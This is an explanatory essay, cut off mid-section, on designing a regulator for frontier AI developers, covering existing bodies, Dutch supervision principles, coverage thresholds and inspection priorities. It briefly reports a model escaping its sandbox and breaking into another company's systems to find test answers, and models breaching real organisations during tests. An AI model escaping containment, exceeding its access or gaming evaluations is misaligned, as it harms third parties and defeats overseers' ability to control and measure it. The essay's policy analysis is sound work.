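# Designing an AI-safety regulator: selectivity, decisiveness, independence and transparency

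## What does an AI-safety regulator do?

An AI-safety regulator is a public body that supervises the companies developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, to prevent those models from causing large-scale harm. Supervision means gathering information about a company, judging it against a norm, and intervening where needed. Few such bodies exist, and all are young. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, has held enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. California adopted a law on the most advanced models in 2025, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. The British and American governments also run testing institutes, which depend on the companies' consent. Whoever designs such a regulator must decide how narrowly it should choose its targets, how firmly it should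 act, how independent it should be of government and industry, and how much it should publish.

"Safety" has a special meaning in these laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. European law also requires providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts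 enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### One release, step by step

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Legislators need a measurable definition, so New York defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

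Suppose such a developer has finished training a model that finds flaws in software much better than its predecessor did, and plans to release it in six weeks. The regulator begins by gathering information. It reads the developer's risk assessment and asks for the test results behind it. It may also run a model evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures that stand between a dangerous ability and its misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and watching for suspicious accounts. Testers have reason to want the model both with and without them. Without safeguards, the test measures what the model could do for someone who got past the protection; with them, it measures how hard getting past is. American developers frequently give government testers models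 with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the testing body inside it.)

Next the regulator judges its findings against a norm, which may be a statute, a code of practice or the developer's own published commitments. Suppose this developer has promised stronger protection for any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The regulator must then decide whether the model has this ability and, if it does, whether the protection is strong enough. The developer may report that the model failed the break-in test. That result is weak evidence that it lacks the ability if the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and the regulator needs enough expertise to notice such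 flaws.

The regulator waits until then to decide whether to intervene. It might ask for another week of testing, require a tighter filter, limit the release to vetted customers or keep the model off the market. Most cases begin with conversation. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), describes technical dialogues with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The regulator's work starts again after release, because millions of users will find abilities and weaknesses that a few dozen testers missed.

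Under both American state laws, the developer largely writes the norm in the middle step. A large frontier developer in New York must publish a framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and the protections it will then apply. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer breaks that framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the same rule. Legislators therefore don't have to write technical limits that would soon be out of date, but a developer can limit its obligations under the framework by promising little.

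### Four roles that are easy to confuse

Setting standards, testing models, enforcing rules and investigating incidents are different jobs, and a body that does one well may have no authority to do the others.

A standard-setter decides what counts as adequate. In the United States, many of these standards are voluntary, including those that CAISI helps industry develop. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the body's new name, though the older one is still common.

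A tester produces facts about a model. This is the main work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI also tests models, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. A tester can report a dangerous flaw, but nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator to fill this gap. The institute wants the regulator to be able to compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appears, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

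An enforcer makes companies follow the rules. The EU AI Office is the clearest example, though it also has other roles. It worked with companies and others on the code of practice that now serves as a benchmark for compliance with the AI Act, and it can order its own evaluations. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code.

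An investigator works out why something went wrong. No government body exists solely to do this for AI, but House Republicans proposed one in November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board that would determine what caused major incidents and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. It would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings. This protection from liability is sensible because engineers will be guarded in their answers if they expect to be punished for what they say.

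Combining roles saves money and keeps expertise in one place. The US government has long combined them for cars, with one federal agency that crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and prescribes safety standards (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, Associated Press, 2026). The risk is that nobody else checks the agency's work. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered". In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

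For now such an error does only modest harm, because designation leads only to a voluntary request for early access. The harm would grow under the American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026 that MeriTalk describes in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before release, and would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying them.

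### From training to monitoring

Supervision can begin during training, since release is only a small part of a model's life. European providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and New York's definition of a frontier developer covers a company as soon as it has started a sufficiently large training run.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer tests the model or uses it in-house. Two episodes in July 2026 showed that harm can occur at this stage. An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find test answers. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during security tests because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Help Net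 Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes both. Large frontier developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027, every three months unless the developer and the state agree on another schedule.

Both states' laws require developers to publish a report on a new model when they release it, and large developers must include the results of their risk assessments. The federal order offers the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to its first outside partners.

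After a model is released, the regulator depends on incident reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. New York's definition covers catastrophic harm, death or injury resulting from the loss of control or theft of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers may therefore not have to report a model that breaks into another company's computers but hurts nobody.

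### Why the field is hard to supervise

An AI-safety regulator oversees a handful of companies, while most inspectors oversee hundreds or thousands. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories of the European code of practice, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed. The regulator can get to know each company well, but it cannot inspect a random sample and infer how the rest behave. Having so few developers also makes it harder to keep them anonymous. From 2028, New York's new AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, and an informed reader may guess which developer an incident involved.

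Another difficulty is that developers release new models every few weeks or months, while official procedures take longer. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, and several more models will have appeared before NIST finishes the guide. The American AI Security Act would allow 30 days for each review, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy, so a short-staffed reviewer could lose its say over deployment.

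The developer under supervision holds nearly all the evidence, including the model, the training records and the internal test results, and it knows which tests it chose not to run. Where access is voluntary, it also controls what outsiders see. The Associated Press reports that the leading companies can limit independent evaluators' access and stop using them. Even a regulator with legal powers has to know what to ask for. The AI Office has therefore opened channels that bypass the developer's management, including an anonymous inbox for people who work with AI providers and a complaints route for firms that build products on another company's model.

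The science of testing AI models is not yet settled. In 2023, the British government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* observed that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency. Testing methods have since had to change because many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way. As the Hugging Face break-in suggests, a model may also go looking for the answers to a test, which can make its score a poor measure of its ability. A regulator that acts on such results must expect the developer to dispute the method as well as the conclusion.

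### The bodies that exist in December 2026

In Europe, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems offered by the provider of the model they use, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model.

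California splits the work between two offices. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), while only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement in response to opposition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which can adopt further reporting rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office before they may operate in the state, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and filing it does not mean the developer has been approved as safe.

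CAISI cannot stop a release, but the US government has other ways to do so. In 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commerce Department did this through export controls, and CAISI played only a peripheral part.

Over frontier models and their developers, the existing bodies hold these powers:

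| Body | Demand information | Test models | Stop a release | Fine | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Yes | Yes, and can require access | Yes: restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover | European Commission |
| National authorities under the AI Act | No, a task of the AI Office | No, a task of the AI Office | No, a task of the AI Office | No, a task of the AI Office | European Commission |
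| UK AISI | No | Yes, if the company agrees | No | No | AI Security Institute |
| CAISI (US) | No | Yes, if the company agrees | No | No | NIST |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Compulsory incident reports and risk summaries | No | No | Yes, through the courts: up to $1 million per violation | California Legislature |
| New York: new AI office and Attorney General (from 1 January 2027) | Compulsory incident reports, risk summaries and disclosure statement | No | No | Yes, through the courts: up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; the office itself can charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | New York State Senate |

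## Which principles of good supervision apply?

The bodies that supervise AI in December 2026 differ widely in their powers, and legislators who want to improve on them need a standard of good supervision. Governments have written several for older fields. The Dutch standard is a useful place to start because it covers many kinds of inspectorates and treats selectivity and decisiveness as separate principles.

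### The Dutch framework

The Dutch government set general requirements for supervision after two disasters, a fireworks explosion in Enschede and a café fire in Volendam on New Year's night 2001. The inquiry into the explosion found that the national government had fallen short as adviser, licensing authority and supervisor. In June 2001 the interior minister sent parliament a framework, *De kaderstellende visie op toezicht* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2001). It defined supervision as gathering information, judging and intervening. Different organisations could take on these tasks, and some Dutch inspectorates had no power to intervene.

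The 2001 framework contained only three principles: independence, transparency and professionalism. A supervisor had to be able to establish the facts without influence from the supervised party, the responsible minister or anyone else, and its judgement had to reach parliament and the public as far as possible. The ministry therefore wanted to separate the officials who make policy from those who supervise.

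By 2005 businesses and citizens were instead complaining that too many inspectors came to their door and that several asked for the same information. In May of that year the Ambtelijke Commissie Toezicht-II, a civil-service committee that had tested 17 supervisory arrangements against the 2001 principles, recommended replacing "organised distrust" with "trust, but verify". The cabinet's revised framework, *Minder last, meer effect* ("less burden, more effect"), from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, followed in October. It kept the three existing principles and added three.

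| Principle | Since | Definition in the 2005 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 2005 | The government considers how far citizens, companies and institutions can uphold a rule themselves. Where it does supervise, it weighs risks, costs and benefits to decide how and how much. |
| Decisive | 2005 | The supervisor is soft where it can be and hard where it must be. It has the right powers and makes suitable use of them. |
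| Cooperative | 2005 | Supervisors exchange information and risk profiles, coordinate their visits and avoid asking for the same information twice in a short time. |
| Independent | 2001 | The supervisor gathers information, judges and intervenes without improper influence from the supervised party, policymakers or other interested parties. |
| Transparent | 2001 | The supervisor makes clear why supervision is necessary, what safeguards its independence, what choices it made, what it found and what it achieved. |
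| Professional | 2001 | Inspectors are flexible and have integrity, their organisation plays an independent but coherent part in policy, and the profession keeps developing. |

The ministry introduced selectivity and cooperation largely to reduce the burden on business. A company that had earned trust would receive less supervision, though inspectors would still make occasional visits as "reality checks". In return, the principle of decisiveness meant that the supervisor would step in if a company broke that trust, and in some fields would do so faster and more firmly than it was used to. The ministry's examples were temporarily closing a failing hospital department and banning an airline with unsafe aircraft from flying.

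The pressure to cut burdens did not end demands for more supervision. *Supervision developments in the Netherlands*, a Dutch government presentation, lists both a 25% reduction in the supervisory burden and calls for more supervision after disasters among the political developments of its time.

### How the principles fared

By the end of 2006, every supervisor carried out some form of risk analysis, according to the government's overall progress report, *Modernisering rijkstoezicht*. The ministries' own accounts, collected in *Departementale voortgangsrapportages toezicht 2006* (2006), were more mixed. The Interior Ministry, which had written the framework, admitted that it still lacked systematic risk analysis in much of its supervision of police regions and other public bodies, and planned to fix this in 2007. The exception was its inspectorate for public order and safety, which analysed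 risks systematically but could only publish its findings. UK AISI and CAISI are in a similar position today.

Decisiveness proved harder to assess. Most supervisors had a reasonably complete set of measures, but nobody could say whether they used it well, because they had barely begun to measure effects. According to *Modernisering rijkstoezicht*, a supervisor can easily count its interventions, but it struggles to show that they caused companies to comply, and it cannot work out what it would have to do to limit disasters like Enschede to a given number per century. This last problem is especially severe for an AI-safety regulator, because the harms it exists to prevent are rare or have never happened.

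After the 2008 financial crisis, the six principles became norms for the people who supervise the supervisors. In *Toezicht op afstand* (2011), the Dutch Finance Ministry applied them to its own oversight of the central bank and the financial markets authority, and expected both bodies to follow them too. Under "decisive", the ministry compared its powers with an intervention pyramid, a range of measures that runs from persuasion at the base to drastic steps at the top. It found that the minister had only one legal power between persuasion and drastic steps such as dismissing a supervisor's directors or rejecting its whole budget. The ministry reasoned that a body with only extreme options will hardly ever use them, and it planned to add powers to issue general policy rules and to set conditions for the budget in advance.

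On transparency, the ministry found that its strict duty of secrecy about supervised firms could conflict with its wish to inform parliament. It proposed a clearer legal basis for telling parliament about firms that had gone bankrupt.

None of this proves that the principles made the Netherlands safer. The 2005 committee examined the conditions for supervision but not its effectiveness, and the later reports contain plans and procedures but few measured outcomes. They do show that officials who checked their own organisation against the principles found specific gaps.

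### Other lists of principles

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, has an older list of principles of good regulation. It adopted them in January 1991, and they became part of the agency's culture, as Wellock (2017) recounts. The five principles, defined in the NRC's *Values*, are independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability. Selectivity falls under efficiency, which includes the rule that regulatory activity should match the reduction in risk it achieves, and decisiveness falls under reliability, which includes prompt, fair and decisive action. The NRC also states that independence "does not imply isolation" and that the regulator must openly seek facts and opinions from licensees and the public, then give explicit reasons for its decision.

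*Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out eleven principles. The OECD later turned them into a checklist and added a twelfth criterion, a "reality check" of actual performance. One of the eleven, selectivity, means leaving enforcement to market forces, private companies and civil society wherever possible. Concentrating inspections on the greatest risks is a separate principle, "risk focus and proportionality". The Dutch use "selectivity" for both ideas, so a regulator that promises to be "selective" may mean that it will focus its inspections on the greatest risks or that it will inspect less.

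The financial crisis led to a stricter list of principles. In 2010, José Viñals and Jonathan Fiechter wrote *The Making of Good Supervision: Learning to Say "No"* for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Six Dutch market supervisors, including the central bank and the competition authority, drew on it for the Markttoezichthoudersberaad's *Criteria voor goed toezicht* (2013). They took from the IMF paper the view that good supervision is intrusive, critical, proactive and tenacious, and that supervisors should keep looking for new risks and be especially critical when the industry is doing well.

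Legal scholarship at Utrecht University on Dutch market supervision reduces good supervision to only three key principles: independence, transparency and accountability. Independence protects the supervisor from political and market influence, while transparency and accountability keep an independent supervisor democratically legitimate.

| List | Principles | Where effort should go | Firm action |
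|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch framework, 2005 | Selective, decisive, cooperative, independent, transparent, professional | Where others cannot uphold the rule, and where risks justify the cost | A principle of its own |
| NRC, 1991 | Independence, openness, efficiency, clarity, reliability | In proportion to the risk reduction achieved (under efficiency) | Prompt, fair and decisive (under reliability) |
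| OECD, 2014 | Eleven, including selectivity, risk focus and proportionality, responsive regulation and transparent governance | Where market forces and private action fall short, then in proportion to risk | Depends on the profile and behaviour of each business (under responsive regulation) |
| IMF paper, 2010 | Intrusive, critical, proactive, tenacious, alert to new risks | Both single institutions and the whole system | The supervisor must compel measures that reduce risk |
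| Utrecht legal scholarship | Independence, transparency, accountability | Outside the three key principles | Outside the three key principles |

The lists agree most on openness and independence and differ most on how far a supervisor should trust the companies. When each list was written helps explain this difference. The Dutch wrote theirs when businesses were complaining about inspectors, and the IMF paper appeared after the collapse of banks whose supervisors had not said no to them.

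### The six principles applied to frontier AI

Independence also applies to an AI regulator, and the Dutch definition is demanding because it covers all three supervisory tasks. A testing institute that reaches its own judgements but depends on the developer for the model, the tools and the time to test does not gather information independently. The 2005 framework calls for a supervisor that collects information independently, if possible with the company's cooperation. For AI, this implies a legal right of access that the regulator can use when cooperation fails.

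Transparency also applies, with the same five objects. The Dutch framework already makes exceptions for sensitive business data, and an AI-safety regulator would need another for findings that could help an attacker. Under one Dutch rule, the more freedom a supervisor has to interpret a norm, the more it must consult and explain. This rule suits AI especially well because norms such as "adequate protection" leave a great deal of freedom.

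Cooperation needs a finer distinction than the Dutch made, between sharing documents and dividing up tests. A developer may have to explain the same model to the AI Office, two American states and a testing institute. Preparing four versions of one risk assessment benefits neither the developer nor the public, so regulators should share documents as freely as confidentiality allows. They should be slower to divide up the testing, because the methods are unsettled and a second team that tests the model in another way may catch an error that the first team missed.

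The case for decisiveness is stronger in AI than in most fields. An inspector can close a hospital department and reopen it a few days later, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies. But the Dutch framework also calls for a businesslike attitude based on established facts, and the facts about a model are often in dispute before its release. The principle of decisiveness therefore needs a rule on how much evidence each measure requires, because without one a cautious official can always wait for another test.

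Selectivity needs the most change. It still applies in part, because a regulator with few testers must decide which models, abilities and stages of development to test. The problem is the idea that a company can earn lighter supervision by behaving well.

There is a serious argument for such trust. In what the Markttoezichthoudersberaad calls "high trust" supervision, the company takes the main responsibility for preventing, detecting and punishing violations because it can see them best, which frees the supervisor to concentrate on its own priorities. AI developers have a very large advantage in seeing violations, and a regulator that tried to repeat all their work would fail.

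Three features of frontier AI weaken the argument. The first is that a good record is poor evidence of safety when the harm is rare. Suppose a developer's models carried a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, an alarming level of risk. The chance of five clean years in a row would still be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The regulator would probably see a clean record and conclude that it could supervise the developer less.

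A developer's record also covers only the models it has already built. An airline that maintains its aircraft well this year will probably fly much the same aircraft next year, but a developer's next model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, and the old safeguards may not work against those new capabilities.

Finally, the Dutch could rely on private certification. *Modernisering rijkstoezicht* describes how an industry can agree on standards and hire private firms to certify companies against them. The supervisor then visits certified companies less often, and may eventually treat a certificate as equivalent to compliance. Private bureaus already certified merchant ships in this way. AI has no comparably settled standards for a certifier to apply, and NIST is still consulting on how to measure uplift. The Dutch themselves began to doubt their model. After several incidents,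 the Government of the Netherlands listed the limits of trust, certification and system-based supervision among the subjects under discussion.

The 2005 committee's "trust, but verify" could solve this problem if the regulator trusts particular claims instead of companies. It could rerun a few of the tests a developer reports for a new model, without announcing in advance which ones. If the results match, the regulator accepts the rest for that model. If they don't, it examines everything. Whatever the outcome, it starts again with the next model. The developer still does most of the testing and has a reason to do it honestly.

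### What the six leave out

The Dutch principle of professionalism mostly concerns conduct, training and organisation. An inspector can be flexible, honest and well trained in inspection and still miss the flaws in a model evaluation. The NRC's principle of efficiency is closer to what an AI-safety regulator needs, because it demands "the highest technical and managerial competence". For an AI-safety regulator, though, technical ability should be a separate principle. The regulator must be able to run model evaluations itself, or at least check someone else's, and must keep that ability up to date as the models change. Otherwise it has to rely on the developer's judgement and is not independent in practice.

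Decisiveness in the Dutch sense includes the proper use of powers, but defining it that way does not make supervisors willing to use them. A supervisor that says no to a large and popular company is sure to face immediate consequences, while the harm it prevents may never become visible. The Markttoezichthoudersberaad therefore wants supervisors to take risks when necessary and to act against prevailing opinion and established interests.

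The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 shows what can happen when a regulator lacks the will to act. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a meeting of former American nuclear regulators, where one participant recalled that engineers at the plant's operator had known of the risk of a 16-metre tsunami, yet the regulator did nothing. This is one person's account, but more information would not have fixed the failure it describes.

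A legislature can make inaction more visible, even though it cannot order officials to be brave. The law could require the regulator to record a signed decision, with reasons, whenever its own staff conclude that a model has crossed a danger threshold, even if the decision is to do nothing. An official who has to sign such a document will find it harder to neglect the matter.

The largest omission from the Dutch framework is accountability. A regulator is accountable if it must explain its conduct to somebody who can question it and impose consequences. Under transparency, the framework does include a public annual report on what the supervisor achieved, but a report alone is not enough for accountability, because its readers may have no right to ask for more. The framework could leave the rest to the constitution because most inspectorates worked under a minister who answered to parliament.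 An AI-safety regulator that is more independent of ministers loses some of this accountability and needs another way to provide it.

Secrecy widens the gap, because the public cannot judge a regulator's decision on a dangerous model if the test results must stay confidential. The Dutch Finance Ministry's proposal to tell parliament more about firms after they had failed would help little here, because a failure may be the catastrophe the regulator exists to prevent. Somebody outside the regulator must be able to see the confidential file while the decision still matters. This could be a parliamentary committee with security clearance, a public auditor or a court.

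The regulator must also account for what it can measure, since it cannot count the catastrophes it averted. It can report how many of the developers' claims it checked, how many of those turned out to be wrong, how long it took to respond to a warning, and how often it overruled its own technical staff. The Markttoezichthoudersberaad made accountability a criterion in 2013, and wants supervisors to measure their effects, learn from the results and explain them to the public.

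### Are such lists too vague to be useful?

A sceptic can make a good case against these principles. No regulator would claim to be indiscriminate, timid, secretive and amateurish, so any regulator can easily promise the opposite. "Soft where possible, hard where necessary" does not specify when firmness becomes necessary, which is the only point in dispute. Two regulators can both promise selectivity and mean different things. The body that wrote the Dutch principles was itself behind in applying them.

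Independence has been first on the NRC's list of principles since 1991. Yet in 2025 the president removed one of its commissioners, its most senior staff manager and its general counsel also lost their posts, and an administration official told the agency to "rubber-stamp" reactor designs that another department had approved. The former regulators in Bowen and Ponangi's summary saw these events as a broad challenge to the agency's independence. Listing independence as a principle could not prevent them, and one participant argued that even the statutory limits on removing a commissioner had not done so.

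A list of principles can reveal conflicts that an agency would otherwise settle by habit. The Dutch market supervisors noticed that vague norms require close contact with companies, which increases the risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. In its progress report, the government identified another conflict. A supervisor is more effective when it tailors its measures to each company, but it can then be accused of being arbitrary. That accusation will come quickly in AI, where every company is a special case.

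Both sides are right, because a list of principles cannot settle individual cases but can help legislators design a regulator. A regulator that cites "proportionality" or "decisiveness" as the reason for a decision has explained very little. The list works for design if legislators turn each principle into a rule that outsiders can check, and decide in advance which principle takes priority when two conflict. The Dutch framework does this in one place. A minister may change an inspectorate's supervision plan, but must give reasons and make the change public. Anyone can check whether a minister has followed that rule, and it settles a conflict between independence and democratic control that naming the two principles would not resolve.

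## Which companies and models should it examine?

Selectivity involves two choices. Legislators first decide which companies and models the law covers, and the regulator then decides which of those to examine closely. Mistakes by legislators are harder to fix, because a regulator usually has no power over a company the law doesn't cover and may not know that it exists.

### Who falls under the law

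Legislators most often decide which models to regulate by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act has two compute thresholds. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose above 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", its term for danger on the scale of a whole society or market, and the provider must assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 and New York's law both start at 10^26.

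Compute is useful as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Its provider would have to meet the European duties on systemic risk, but SB 53 would not apply.

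Compute is only a proxy for ability, though, and the relation between them keeps changing. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after a little more than three years. A model with that ability would then no longer be covered by the Californian law, although it would be no less dangerous. Developers can also raise ability with little extra training compute by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, or by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

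California, like New York, combines compute with company size. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which exempts university groups and start-ups. The threshold would also exempt a laboratory that spends billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. That laboratory would still have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

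A threshold based on measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about. The American executive order of June 2026 uses one, with a classified test. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. A weak test will also leave a dangerous model outside the rules, so a developer that runs its own test has little reason to make it hard.

Finally, officials can designate models case by case. The AI Act lets the Commission do this for a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. The Commission says it can base the decision on the model's autonomy, its access to tools or its number of business users. Designation can correct the errors of any formula, but it takes time, the provider can contest it, and officials must first know about the model.

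A regulator could miss models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act places duties on providers that put a model on the European market. Its recitals exclude a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research could argue that it has no duties for that model. The American state laws cover more of these models because they define a frontier developer by whether it trains a frontier model, regardless of whether it sells it.

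Four invented models show how the criteria differ:

| Model | AI Act, 10^25 presumption | SB 53, heavier duties | Capability test | AI Act designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale, 2 × 10^26 operations, rich developer | Covered | Covered | Covered if it passes the danger mark | Unnecessary |
| Same size, internal use only, developer without revenue | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered only if somebody tests it | Probably not available |
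| On sale, 5 × 10^24 operations, strong hacking ability | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Possible |
| On sale, 2 × 10^25 operations, outdated and weak | Covered, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Not covered | Unnecessary |

The second model is the most worrying because people outside the company may not know it exists. Measuring ability more accurately wouldn't reveal it, so the company would have to tell the government about it.

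### Why registration comes first

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that governments should register frontier models before trying to settle the detailed rules. She notes that most regulation depends on a register. American authorities know which cars, pesticides and medical devices are on the market because somebody had to register them. For most technologies, officials and academics can also buy the product, take it apart and test it. They can't do this with a frontier model, because its developer keeps the methods secret and few outsiders could afford to reproduce it. Governments therefore know mostly what the companies choose to tell them, while leading scientists disagree about whether the dangers are real.

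Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register in July 2023. A developer that wanted to deploy its most advanced models in a country would have to disclose their size, training compute and data, the tests it had run, and what it knew of their capabilities and risks. It would not have to meet any safety standard. The disclosure would go to the government in confidence, with penalties for fraud or omissions. The proposed threshold was just above the largest model of the time, GPT-4. They chose it because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that point, and did not claim that models became dangerous there.

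Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. This would give developers, including foreign ones the regulator could otherwise hardly reach, a commercial reason to register. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not yet looked for, the government could suspend registrations, and buyers would have to stop using the models.

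The argument for registering models first is strong, because every threshold in the table works better if the regulator already has a list of models and a rough description of each. A register also needs a threshold, but a mistake there does less harm. If registration takes a few days of paperwork, legislators can set the threshold low and accept that the list will include many harmless models. They could not set it that low for a duty to run months of safety tests.

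The proposal is weaker for models that nobody buys. A developer that uses its own model in-house has no customer to check the register, and Hadfield's duty to register starts with deployment. A register meant to cover internal models should therefore require registration when a large training run starts. Hadfield also leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers should have to check the register. The supplier can't cut off a copy it no longer controls, so the off switch would work only if the business obeyed.

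Existing laws contain parts of this scheme. The European Commission explains that providers in the EU notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk through a secure platform. They must also keep technical documentation that the Office can demand, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. New York's disclosure statement will identify the large developers but not describe their models, and neither law requires buyers to check.

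### Whom to examine closely

Once the regulator has identified the companies it oversees, it has to divide its time among them. Inspectorates usually rank their targets by a risk score, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A workshop with a 10% yearly chance of a €200,000 accident scores €20,000, and one with a 1% chance of a €1 million accident scores €10,000, so the inspector visits the first more often. This method works if accidents are common enough to estimate their probability by counting them.

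A developer's record of no AI catastrophes is weak evidence that its risk is low, and pooling the whole industry's records hardly helps. If ten developers have each worked for three years without a catastrophe, and each had the same independent probability p of causing one in any year, the chance of that record is (1 − p)^30, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 9.5%. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly probability of one in a million or one in eleven. If a catastrophe causes $1 billion in damage, the figure in New York's definition, the score (probability times harm) could be anywhere from $1,000 to about $90 million a year. Whoever supplies the probability decides the ranking, and the developer has both the most information and the strongest interest in a low number.

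Multiplying probability by harm also gives very different situations the same score. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths scores the same as ten certain deaths. A government can learn from ten deaths and change its rules, but it may have no chance to do so after the larger disaster. The score measures how dangerous a company is, but the regulator also needs to know how much an inspection would reduce the danger. Two field studies are relevant to that question.

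### Two studies of inspections

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) ran an experiment on 960 plants with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of the plants, and it had to allocate the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose where to go. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose, which suggested that the officials knew something about where the worst pollution was.

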